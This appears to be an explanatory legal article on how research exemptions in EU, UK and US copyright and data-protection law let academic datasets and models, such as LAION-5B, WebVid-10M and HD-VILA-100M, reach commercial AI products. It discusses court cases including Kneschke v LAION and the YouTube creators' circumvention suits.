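# Research exemptions and the passage of academic data and models into commercial AI

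## What is a research exemption, and how can work done under one end up in a commercial AI product?

A research exemption is a rule, approval or licence that lets people use material for research on easier terms than for other purposes. Under EU copyright law, a university may copy articles in bulk without asking the publishers. Under data-protection law, a hospital may reuse patient records for a study that nobody had planned when the patients came in. These exemptions matter for AI because a model is trained on large quantities of text, images and records, much of which belongs to someone or describes someone, and because a company can later sell a model that started as a research project.

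AI projects rely on four kinds of research exemption: copyright exceptions, relief under data-protection law, ethics approval, and research-only licences or contracts. One project may need all four.

### Who grants what, to whom

Legislators grant copyright exceptions, and the important ones for AI cover text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or data, which usually requires copying them. Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) obliges member states to let research organisations, including hospitals that do research, and cultural heritage institutions make those copies without the owners' permission. The directive's *Title I General Provisions* requires a research organisation to work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company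 with decisive influence over the organisation may not get preferential access to the results.

The researchers must first have lawful access to the material, for example through a subscription or because it is free online. They may keep their copies in secure storage so that others can check the results, and publishers can't use contract terms to prohibit mining, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a legal commentary. Companies get a weaker exception for text and data mining, which an owner can block by reserving the mining rights. American researchers rely instead on fair use, a defence that judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

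Legislators also grant research exemptions from data-protection rules. An organisation can claim one without applying, but must be able to justify the claim. Under the European principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose for which it was collected or for compatible purposes. Using the data for anything other than the original purpose is called secondary use, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) presumes that secondary use for scientific research is compatible. Soh (2021), in *Building Legal Datasets*, found a similar rule in California's privacy act but none in China's.

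The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted a six-factor test for what counts as scientific research. Under its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which were open for comment until 25 June 2026, the work should be methodical, ethical, open to verification and independent, aim at general knowledge and wellbeing, and be capable of adding to what science knows. A company can meet all six factors. The British test is looser. The *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, commercial or not, though stricter limits apply to data that an organisation first collected on the basis of consent.

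EU research exemptions depend mostly on the type of organization in copyright law and on the type of work in data-protection law. A drug company that runs a proper clinical trial therefore counts as a scientific researcher under the GDPR but as an ordinary commercial user under the copyright directive.

Ethics approval comes from a committee, which normally approves one project at a time and requires the participants' consent. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), institutional review boards, the committees that apply the rule, may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without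 it. Researchers may also seek broad consent, which covers future research of a general kind instead of one named study. Where applicable, the consent form must mention that someone may profit commercially. These rules don't cover de-identified data, meaning data without names and other direct identifiers, even though someone can occasionally still trace it to a person.

Finally, whoever holds a dataset or a model can write an exemption into a licence or a data agreement (the contract under which a data holder supplies data or samples), on any conditions the recipient accepts. SHARE, a set of language models for the social sciences and humanities, was trained on open-access scholarship under the EU's research exceptions. According to *SHARE* (2026), the team judged it unfeasible to ask every author for permission, and released the models under a licence that forbids commercial use. The licence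 also forbids distillation, the training of another model on a model's outputs, because a company could otherwise extract the models' value without taking the models themselves.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose that a university hospital in the EU wants software that finds early lung cancer on chest scans. The case is invented.

At the collection stage, the hospital scans patients to treat them, which involves no research exemption. It may also ask them for broad consent. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short summary of the draft guidelines, describes a similar case in which a network of university hospitals pools treatment records, with codes in place of names, for projects that can't yet be foreseen but fall within agreed medical fields. Broad consent is enough there because the hospitals add safeguards. An ethics committee reviews every project, researchers accept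 strict terms of use, and the consent expires after five years.

Next comes the dataset, a collection of individual records that machine-learning researchers call examples. Here an example is a scan together with a radiologist's verdict on it. The team takes 100,000 scans from the hospital archive. It adds figures and captions from medical journals to which the hospital library subscribes, and a few thousand scans from another university, whose data agreement allows non-commercial research only. The permissions now differ by ingredient:

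- For the hospital's own scans, the team relies on the GDPR's presumption for research and on its ethics committee. It also needs a specific legal ground for using health data, and national law may add conditions.
- For the journal figures, it relies on the TDM exception.
- For the borrowed scans, it relies on the contract, alongside the data-protection rules that follow any identifiable patient record.

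In the United States the hospital would need the patients' authorisation, or a board's waiver of it, under the health-privacy law HIPAA.

The team then trains the model by running an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until it performs well on the examples. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes this as encoding features of the training data in the model, and treats how much of any one work a model contains as a hard question, both conceptually and empirically. The permissions from the dataset stage still cover the team, since training the model is the research.

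In the last stage, a company builds the weights into usable software, perhaps after fine-tuning the model (training it further on its own data), and sells the result to clinics. The permissions that covered the research cover less of this stage. If the company also wants the scans, for product development that doesn't qualify as research, the compatibility test that the researchers could skip applies again, because the EDPB draft requires it whenever research data is used for a non-research purpose. The copyright directive's recitals contain rules for storing the copies but none for a model that researchers trained on them. The ethics committee approved only a study, and the other university's contract prohibits the sale.

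### Four ways across the line

The simplest route from research to company is public release. *Unsettled Law* (2024) poses a legal puzzle in which one body may not copy certain data, another may because it does academic research, and the second then publishes everything for the first to download. The paper leaves open whether that is a problem, and whether it becomes one if the company paid for the collection or is a partner in it. LAION, a German non-profit, published the image dataset used to train the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. Lee and colleagues point out that a permissive licence on such a dataset is void if the person who attached it had no right to grant it, and that the company's good faith is no defence. Patient scans are harder to release, since Soh reads data-protection law as barring the open publication of personal data without proper anonymisation, even for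 research, so our hospital would more plausibly publish the model's weights.

A hospital can also license or sell what it has. Universities and hospitals call this technology transfer, and many have an office for it. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from half a million volunteers, supplies companies directly under data agreements. In such deals, British law makes the supplier responsible for most of the purpose-limitation question. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that hands over personal data may be doing further processing, but one that receives the data for the first time is not.

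Shared funding or staff blurs the line between academic and commercial research even before any data or models are transferred. A company may pay for doctoral students or lend computers, or a professor may work two days a week in its laboratory. EU legislators meant to allow some of this. The TDM exception covers research organisations in public-private partnerships and lets them use a partner's tools, but not if a company has control that could give it preferential access to the results. The EDPB also accepts collaboration in its example of a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university faculty. The partners submit the project to the university's ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper, and it remains scientific research even though the start-up may use the findings commercially.

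A company can also do the research itself. It can claim data-protection relief if its work counts as scientific research, but it can't use the EU copyright exception for research organisations. Because no data or model passes between organisations, there is no contract or licence for an outsider to inspect. The same staff move from research to building a product on the same servers, and only they could say when the change happened.

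### Three outcomes

Work done under a research exemption can reach a commercial product in three ways. The terms may allow both the research and the commercial product. The exemption may cover the research without addressing what happens afterward. Or someone may have breached a condition.

The lung-cancer software can fall into all three categories at once. If the patients' consent and the hospital's legal ground extend to commercial development, the hospital's own scans are allowed throughout. The journal figures are allowed at the first step, and the TDM exception sets no rule for the second. Using the borrowed scans is a breach. Each ingredient therefore has to be classified separately, and a clinic that wants to know what it has bought would need the software's provenance, the record of where the data came from and on what terms.

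The answer also depends on location. If an American hospital strips the identifiers from its scans, the Common Rule no longer covers them and so doesn't restrict a later sale. The Congressional Research Service lists as a related question for Congress whether the protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable information to develop AI applications. It also notes the concern that AI is making supposedly anonymous data easier to trace to individuals.

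### Laundering, or the point of public research

In autumn 2022, Andy Baio, an American technologist who writes the blog Waxy, criticized the movement of academic data and models into commercial AI as "data laundering". Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) reproduces his central argument that companies can "avoid accountability and potential legal liability" by leaving data collection and training to non-commercial bodies. Baio wrote that it was unclear whether training on copyrighted work infringes copyright, and that infringement is harder to establish when the collection and training take place in a non-commercial setting. His criticism applies even when nobody breaks a condition, and is aimed at cases where no rule governs the move from research to commercial use.

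Lee and colleagues analyse the charge under US fair use, and their reading suggests that the manoeuvre gives companies less legal protection than Baio feared. Judges consider whether a use is commercial, and a dataset that a non-profit gives away looks non-commercial. But if the company that trains on the dataset also funded it, a court may take the company's conduct into account in judging the dataset. A court could also find the dataset fair and the model unfair, so a company that does its own training would have to defend that separately. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) similarly warns that commercial developers cannot assume that what was lawful as basic research stays lawful in a product, and that copyright owners might hold a "sort of lien or shadow" over the software. These are scholars' readings, not rulings, and Baio's point still has some force where the non-profit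 also trains the model and the company takes only the finished weights. Lee and colleagues also think a court might go easier on a company that didn't know its dataset was infringing, which would reward companies for not asking.

The defence of moving academic work into commercial products is that public funders often want the research they support to be used commercially. European Union legislators justified the text and data mining (TDM) exception partly by citing a research policy that "encourages universities and research institutes to collaborate with the private sector". The GDPR's recitals count technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. A hospital that develops a cancer detector may need a company to certify, sell and maintain it before it can help patients elsewhere.

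This argument is persuasive for the lung scans but less so for a model that generates text or pictures. Under the same directive, copyright owners get no compensation for research mining because legislators thought an exception limited to scientific bodies would do them minimal harm. A cancer detector fits that assumption, since nobody uses one as a substitute for reading a journal, but an image generator can compete with the pictures it was trained on. If the patients have a grievance, it is about what they agreed to rather than competition.

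Researchers have their own interest in keeping scientific mining separate from the training of generative AI. The directive is now under review, and in July 2026 ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, urged legislators to preserve Article 3 and not to conflate the two.

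## What do copyright exceptions for research allow, and where do they stop?

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, Articles 3 and 4. The European academies want legislators to preserve Article 3. Companies have to rely on Article 4. Neither lets anyone publish the mined works or sell copies of them.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
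| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access | Lawful access to the work | Lawful access to the work |
| Owner's opt-out | None | Yes, and for works online it must be machine-readable |
| Storage of copies | Secure storage for research, including checking results | As long as the mining requires |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Enforceable |

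The opt-out matters most in practice, because a picture agency can use it against companies but not against a university that has lawful access.

Lawyers disagree about whether training a generative model fits the directive's definition of mining, which covers any automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*, reports that most lawyers now accept that it does, though it is unclear whether the definition covers every copy developers make in the process. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training*, argues that mining may be part of training but isn't the same thing. If Rosati is right, the exceptions don't fully cover training by universities either.

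### Which organisations qualify

Besides universities and hospitals, any entity whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research, can use Article 3 if it passes one test about money and another about control.

The directive requires a research organisation to work on a non-profit basis, reinvest its profits or have a recognised public-interest mission. Public funding, a provision in national law or a public contract can be evidence of such a mission.

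The control test excludes a research institute from Article 3 when a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. For example, an institute can't use Article 3 if a drug company holds most of its votes and sees its results six months before anyone else. If a company with no votes pays for the same early access, the article's wording doesn't exclude the institute. The directive's recitals, which guide interpretation, are slightly stricter about companies with control, because under them it is enough that control through shares or membership could lead to preferential access.

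Quintais calls this a complex definition and expects member states to implement it differently. He wants it treated as a single EU concept and thinks the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle what it means. Until then, national judges decide how much corporate involvement is allowed, and the leading case is German.

### Kneschke v LAION

In April 2023 the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a dataset from LAION, the non-profit whose data helped train Stable Diffusion. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), he asked LAION to remove them, and LAION replied that it kept only a database of links to images publicly available online.

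This was true of the finished dataset, but LAION had to copy images to build it. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's press release, describes the process. LAION started from an American dataset that listed the web addresses and descriptions of images. It downloaded the image at each address and used software to check whether the image matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and recorded the addresses and descriptions of the rest. The resulting dataset contained 5.85 billion image-text pairs and was free for anyone to download.

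In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website. Since at least January of that year, the agency's terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site. Kneschke sued LAION for an injunction over this single download, and no AI company is a party to the case.

Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* lists LAION's three defences as the rule that allows temporary copies, the mining exceptions, and the photographer's implied consent. The mining exceptions decided the case in both Hamburg courts.

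The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024, relying only on section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which puts Article 3 into German law. The judges held that creating a dataset can itself be scientific research, even if the people collecting the data have no research questions of their own. They thought it sufficient that LAION offered the dataset free to scientists.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, also in Hamburg, dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It agreed with the lower court about section 60d and added a second ground, section 44b, the German version of Article 4. Section 44b would have allowed LAION to download the photograph even if it had been an ordinary company.

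### Why commercial use didn't defeat the exception

The appeal judges classed creating the dataset as applied research, a methodical and verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the judges gave weight to LAION's novel filtering method, which used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Commercial developers could also use the dataset, but the judges considered this inherent in open-source work, whose results are available to everyone.

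Kneschke also argued that companies controlled LAION. Some of its members worked for Google or for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. LAION had received computing power from outside, and there had been a payment of $5,000 for access to data. The judges found that none of this amounted to decisive influence. They reasoned that funding research doesn't mean controlling its agenda, and that employees of technology companies may belong to a non-profit as long as they don't steer it on their employer's behalf.

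The burden of proof made this harder for Kneschke, who had to show decisive influence when most of the evidence for it would be inside LAION or the companies. Free publication, which Andy Baio called laundering, also helps an organisation pass the control test in Article 3, since a company can hardly have preferential access to something that everyone can download at the same moment. If a company privately funded a dataset and then asked for it to be published, the wording of the test would probably not exclude the organisation that made it from the exception.

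Rosati had criticised the first Hamburg ruling for treating LAION as a research organisation without examining the definition closely, and for conflating mining with training. She expects that commercial developers may turn to Article 3 by working with organisations that qualify, because its beneficiaries needn't respect opt-outs. The IFPI, the recording industry's trade body, requested the study behind her argument. The appeal judges addressed part of her criticism by examining LAION's funding and staff. But they set a high threshold for control and read "scientific research" generously, so her broader worry about commercial developers remains.

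### Why the opt-out failed

Since LAION qualified for the research exception, the agency's ban didn't affect the outcome. The appeal judges discussed it anyway, and Freshfields suggests they wanted to make their judgment harder to overturn on further appeal.

The appeal judges accepted that an agency's opt-out can protect the photographer whose work it licenses, and that the opt-out needn't mention text and data mining by name. But German law requires a reservation for online works to be machine-readable, and the agency had written its ban in ordinary English. The lower court had leaned towards accepting plain language. The appeal judges held that a machine must be able to interpret the reservation as well as detect it, using the technology available at the time of the download.

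Kneschke pointed out that tools such as ChatGPT can read terms of service. The judges replied that such tools weren't widely established in 2021. He also argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable tool at the time, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The ruling leaves open whether the same sentence on the same website would bar a company from downloading the photograph today. Owners have a good argument that it would, because a language model can easily interpret the sentence, but no final German ruling has yet confirmed this.

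The judges also had to apply the three-step test, under which an exception may cover only certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. They found that an internal analysis of a photograph doesn't compete with selling it. Kneschke replied that future models might compete with him, but the judges considered that risk too abstract to block the preparatory step. They also noted that the law had given him the chance to opt out. That reason applies to Article 4 but wouldn't apply to Article 3, which doesn't let owners opt out.

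### What the Hamburg judges left open

The appeal judges held that comparing a picture with its description is itself mining, because it generates information about whether the two match. They therefore did not need to decide whether training a generative model is also mining.

Law firms differ on whether the ruling covers AI training. Bird & Bird writes that the court extended the exception to the training of generative AI, citing the judges' reference to the EU's AI Act. Freshfields writes that the judges regarded later training on the dataset as scientific research. The blog Technology's Legal Edge and Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) both say that the ruling covers only the making of the dataset. The Federal Court's press release supports the narrower reading, since it reports that the appeal court thought later training irrelevant to its conclusion under section 44b. The judges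 may well have been sympathetic to training, but they didn't need to rely on that to decide the case.

### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the case concerned only the creation of the dataset, not any later training, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute. He confirmed that LAION's download was a reproduction, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it.

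Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION hadn't been mining, since mining means evaluating large amounts of data and the software had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The first argument would oddly exclude almost any large analysis from the definition of mining, because computers do such analyses by repeating small steps.

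Koch also said that the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported a few days after the hearing that the German judges were poised to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the judges refer the case, they will issue a list of questions that day, and the photographer could wait a long time for the answers. The Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, in 2025 and had still not set a date for a judgment in early November 2026.

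### Does a company that trains on the dataset need its own permission?

Under EU law, a company needs its own legal basis for the copies it makes. Article 3 protects copying by a research organisation, and using the result doesn't extend that protection to a company.

LAION's dataset contains addresses and descriptions of images but not the images themselves, so a developer that wants to train on it must download them again. Each download is a new copy by a new user, and LAION's success in court doesn't give the developer a defence. If the developer is an ordinary company, it can't use Article 3 and must either get a licence or rely on Article 4, which requires it to respect any valid opt-out. On the Hamburg judges' reasoning, the relevant date is that of the developer's own download. A photographer whose agency failed to reserve the rights properly in 2021 could therefore still exclude a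 company that downloads the same picture in 2026, if the rights have been properly reserved by then.

Training involves further copies. As an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, developers usually copy works into a dataset, format them and process them in training, and this is generally illegal unless an exemption applies. European judges and advisers haven't agreed on whether Article 4 is that exemption:

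- On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music-rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics. The summary in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025) states that section 44b covers copying to assemble training material but not copying during training itself. An appeal is pending.
- The same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator, on 31 July 2026. The law firm SKW Schwarz reports that the judges found songs reproducibly contained in two versions of the model, and that they rejected the mining exception.
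- Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a more permissive view in Like Company v Google on 3 November 2026. According to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026), he considers that Article 4 usually covers the use of protected works to train a language model. His opinion doesn't bind the court.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the judges in the OpenAI case objected to memorisation because lyrics that stay in the finished model no longer serve any analysis, and that they distinguished the case from LAION's for that reason. Szpunar's "usually" leaves room for a different result when a model can reproduce what it was trained on. A company could then be entitled to train on a photograph but not to keep a recognisable copy of it in the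 model. Rosati goes further, concluding that no existing exception fully covers unlicensed training and that developers will have to buy licences.

Baio's charge still has some practical force even if companies need their own permission. LAION's work saves developers from having to find billions of images and check their captions. Copyright owners also have trouble proving what a company did afterwards. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training partly because nobody had shown that Like Company's articles were in Google's training data. Kneschke, by contrast, could find his pictures because LAION had published its list. This made the non-profit easier to sue than a developer that publishes nothing about its training data, even though the non-profit had the stronger legal position.

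### The British rule

The British exception depends on the purpose of the research, whereas Article 3 depends mainly on the type of organisation. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, as long as the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Contracts cannot override this right. A company's laboratory could in principle use the section for a non-commercial study, but a university could not use it to analyse articles for a paying client.

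Unlike Article 3, the section also has a rule on what researchers may do with their copies afterwards. Transferring a copy to someone else, or using it for any other purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. Without that agreement, a British university that mined photographs for a study couldn't give the files to a start-up, or keep using them itself once the project turned commercial.

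This rule applies to copies of the works. It doesn't mention facts that the researcher extracts from them, lists of links, or a trained model, so a British equivalent of LAION that published only links and descriptions might well comply. Rosati notes that much will depend on how courts interpret "research" and "non-commercial". The sole-purpose requirement should exclude a project that has both academic and commercial aims from the start, at least if someone can prove the commercial aim.

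The British government proposed a broader exception in a consultation that opened in December 2024. It would have let companies mine works commercially unless the owners opted out, much as Article 4 does. After strong opposition from the creative industries, ministers reported in March 2026 that they no longer had a preferred option. Section 29A remains the only British exception designed for mining, and commercial developers can't use it for their products.

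### American fair use

The United States has no separate copyright exception for text and data mining. The fair use statute lists scholarship and research among its examples of fair purposes, but courts still weigh four factors in deciding whether a university's use is fair, and a company's use may be fair without a research purpose. Research status helps mainly with the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, and less with the others, such as harm to the market for the original.

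In a May 2025 report on generative AI training, the US Copyright Office described a spectrum of uses. At one end, non-commercial research is likely to be fair if it doesn't enable a model to reproduce portions of the works in its output. At the other, copying from pirate sources to generate competing material is unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. The office also thought that compiling a dataset is rarely the ultimate purpose, and that courts should consider it in the context of the overall use. On that view, a university would have a stronger defence for a dataset it built for its own experiments than for an identical one it built to supply a commercial developer. The report is only advisory, and courts can disagree with it.

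Companies can sometimes train language models on copyrighted books without a research exemption, according to two June 2025 rulings by federal judges in California. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued it had produced too little evidence of market harm, and he warned that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. Alsup assessed the library separately from the training, and a judge who did the same with a university's dataset could approve the research and still object to later uses of the copies.

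On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the commercial developer ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw when it used them to train a rival search tool. The ruling shows that training can fail the fair use test when the product competes directly with the source. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training a chatbot is fair. Publishers who sued Meta in 2026 are also emphasising market harm, along with the use of pirated copies, according to *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (Batliner, 2026).

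### The ImageNet suit

One American case directly concerns ImageNet, a university dataset of nearly 14 million labelled images from the web. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began compiling it in the late 2000s. It became the basis of an annual image recognition competition, and the 2012 winner, AlexNet, persuaded much of the field that larger datasets and neural networks would produce better results.

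EVOX Productions, a company that photographs cars, says that ImageNet includes its pictures without a licence. It sued Stanford on 31 December 2024, according to *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. EVOX originally sued the University of Michigan, Rice University and Baylor College of Medicine too, but the court dismissed those claims. EVOX Productions' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses Stanford of direct infringement, meaning that it copied or distributed the photographs itself, and of contributory infringement, meaning that it is responsible for infringement by others.

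Stanford replied in March 2026 that it had intended ImageNet only for academic research and that this was fair use. The judge has allowed the direct claim to proceed. EVOX doesn't concede that making a dataset, training a model or publishing papers is fair use, but it told the court that these activities weren't the focus of its claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* (2026) finds this distinction hard to follow, since ImageNet was created for research, and regrets that the judge didn't explain why Stanford's fair use arguments didn't apply at that stage. The reason may be that fair use depends on facts, which courts seldom settle at the start of a case. The parties begin arguing in December 2026 over whether the judge can decide the case without a trial.

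EVOX is also suing Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in a separate case over about 104,000 car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that all of them except Hugging Face asked the court in October to dismiss the claims, arguing among other things that training was fair use. Fair use is therefore at issue for both a university and commercial developers, and the judges may reach different answers. Stanford can point to research and scholarship, which will be harder for the developers. But if the judge in its case decides that offering the photographs to the public was a separate act from studying them, Stanford could lose on the distribution of ImageNet even if the research was fair.

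## How did datasets made for research come to train commercial models?

ImageNet's makers paid people to label each photograph. The image and video generators of the 2020s needed far more examples than anyone could label by hand, so researchers wrote programs to collect the web addresses of pictures and videos and the accompanying text. Companies trained models on several of the resulting datasets.

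### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

A private OpenAI dataset inspired LAION-5B. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, the model LAION later used to check captions, and said it had trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. OpenAI released the model but did not release the data. LAION's volunteers wanted an open equivalent, and released 400 million pairs in August 2021 and 5.85 billion in March 2022.

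This took little money. LAION named Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, and Stability AI as sponsors. Christoph Schuhmann, a Hamburg schoolteacher who co-founded LAION, told Bloomberg in 2023 that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had provided computing power that would normally cost $9,000 or $10,000.

LAION put its list of links and captions under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it commercially if they credit the source, and stated that the images remained under their owners' copyright. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION's researchers intended the dataset for research and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models. The licence didn't require anyone to follow that advice.

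The design of Stable Diffusion came from Björn Ommer's computer vision group, which moved from Heidelberg to Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich in 2021. That December, the group and a researcher at Runway, a video software company, published a method called latent diffusion. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. Latent diffusion first compresses each picture into a much smaller code and removes the noise from the code, which needs far less computing.

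Stability AI then paid for a much larger version. Robin Rombach of the Munich group and Patrick Esser of Runway led the work. They trained the model on LAION's two billion English-language image-text pairs, then on a selection of pairs whose images a program had scored as attractive. Mostaque said the computing cost about $600,000, roughly sixty times the value of what he had given LAION.

When the developers released the weights in August 2022, they described the model in the accompanying information sheet as intended for research purposes only. But the licence allowed commercial use, except for a list of harmful applications. Stability AI sold access through its own website, and in October it raised $101 million from investors.

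Andy Baio called this arrangement data laundering. LAION supplied the list of images, the Munich group developed the method, and Stability AI paid for the computing and sold the result. But nobody needed to break a research condition, because neither LAION nor the developers of Stable Diffusion had imposed a binding one. The legal dispute is about the pictures, which none of these groups owned.

Other companies also used LAION's work. Hong and colleagues list Midjourney and Google's Imagen, although Google's paper on the model names the earlier 400-million-pair dataset.

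### WebVid-10M and Make-A-Video

Researchers in the University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group built WebVid-10M in 2021 to train software that finds a video from a written description. They collected about 10 million short captioned clips, mostly watermarked previews from the stock footage agency Shutterstock. Public research grants supported the group. Oxford published the captions and links on terms that allowed only non-commercial research.

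Meta used the list for Make-A-Video, a model it announced in September 2022. Captioned videos were scarce, so Meta's researchers used captioned pictures to teach the model what things look like and videos without captions to teach it how they move. According to their paper, they used 2.3 billion captioned pictures from LAION-5B, the WebVid-10M clips, and 10 million clips from a third research dataset, Microsoft's HD-VILA-100M.

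Make-A-Video is a weaker example of commercial use than Stable Diffusion. Meta published a paper and sample clips but didn't release the model as a product, and a company's laboratory can do non-commercial research. Only Meta knows whether it used the results to improve something it sold, which would have made the use commercial.

Meta could also have paid for the footage. In January 2023, less than four months after announcing Make-A-Video, it agreed with Shutterstock to train its models on the agency's library. Shutterstock later objected to the WebVid dataset, and Oxford withdrew it in February 2024. By then other developers had trained models on it. A text-to-video model that Alibaba's researchers released in 2023 sometimes produced clips with a recognisable Shutterstock watermark.

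### HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M

Microsoft Research Asia, a corporate laboratory, published the third dataset, HD-VILA-100M, in 2021, and no university led the work. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which three YouTube creators filed against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes the dataset. The dataset lists about 100 million clips from 3,098,462 YouTube videos, giving each video's identifier, each clip's start and end times, and the subtitles, but not the video itself.

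Microsoft's licence allows non-commercial research, including research that a company does or funds, but users may not put the data "or any Results" into a commercial offering, or use them to improve a product or service.

In February 2024 researchers at Snap and their academic partners published Panda-70M, which the complaint describes as a refined version of HD-VILA-100M. The team divided 3.8 million YouTube videos into about 70.7 million clips and used AI models to caption each one, because subtitles record what people say, which is often a poor description of what is on the screen.

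The complaint's figures suggest that Panda-70M isn't just a subset of Microsoft's HD-VILA-100M. It has more source videos, and it includes 155 from the channel h3h3 Productions, compared with 146 in HD-VILA-100M. Snap may have added videos or worked from a different version of Microsoft's list. A creator would need to know which of these happened to work out which licence covered a particular clip.

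Piracy Monitor's *YouTube publisher sues Amazon, Apple, OpenAI for allegedly using their videos* describes two more datasets that feature in the creators' suits. Peking University, Microsoft and others made HD-VG-130M, and a French public research institute made HowTo100M with collaborators. Companies therefore helped make at least three of the four datasets. Their stated purpose made them research datasets, and a company could both make such a dataset and use it.

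### The YouTube creators' suits

The three plaintiffs are Ted Entertainment, which runs h3h3 Productions, the golf instructor Matt Fisher, and the golf channel Golfholics. They sued Nvidia in November 2025, ByteDance and Meta in December, Snap in January 2026, and Amazon, Apple and OpenAI in April. Each suit is a proposed class action, in which the plaintiffs want to represent other creators too.

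In the Snap complaint, the creators allege that the company took HD-VILA-100M from a public code-sharing site, knew it was for research only, and used it to build Panda-70M and to develop commercial video generators. HD-VILA-100M contains only pointers to videos, so Snap had to fetch the videos from YouTube. The creators say it used yt-dlp, a free downloading program, on virtual machines that kept changing their internet addresses so that YouTube wouldn't block them. They also allege that Snap scraped YouTube without relying on any research list.

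In their court filings, the creators accuse Apple and Amazon of scraping directly, although Tubefilter's *Copyright lawsuits against AI companies are starting to pay off* (2026) reported that the creators weren't making that accusation. Their claim depends on it, because looking up addresses in a list doesn't circumvent any technical protection.

The creators' only claim is under section 1201(a) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. They don't sue for breach of Microsoft's research licence, and probably couldn't, because they aren't parties to it. They cite the licence in the complaint as evidence that Snap knew what it was doing.

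They also don't sue for copyright infringement. American creators generally have to register a work before suing for infringement, and most YouTube videos are unregistered. Section 1201 claims don't require registration. ByteDance's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2026) gives a second reason, that an infringement claim would have to overcome fair use. ByteDance complains that the creators want damages for copying while denying it that defence.

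Section 1201 sets damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so one act per video in Panda-70M would mean at least $760 million. The proposed class covers only people in the United States, which would reduce the total. The creators argue that each clip counts separately because a user must retrieve it from its own starting point. That is doubtful, because a developer can download a video once and cut every clip from it. Piracy Monitor reports a demand of up to $150,000 per violation, but that is the maximum for wilful copyright infringement, not circumvention.

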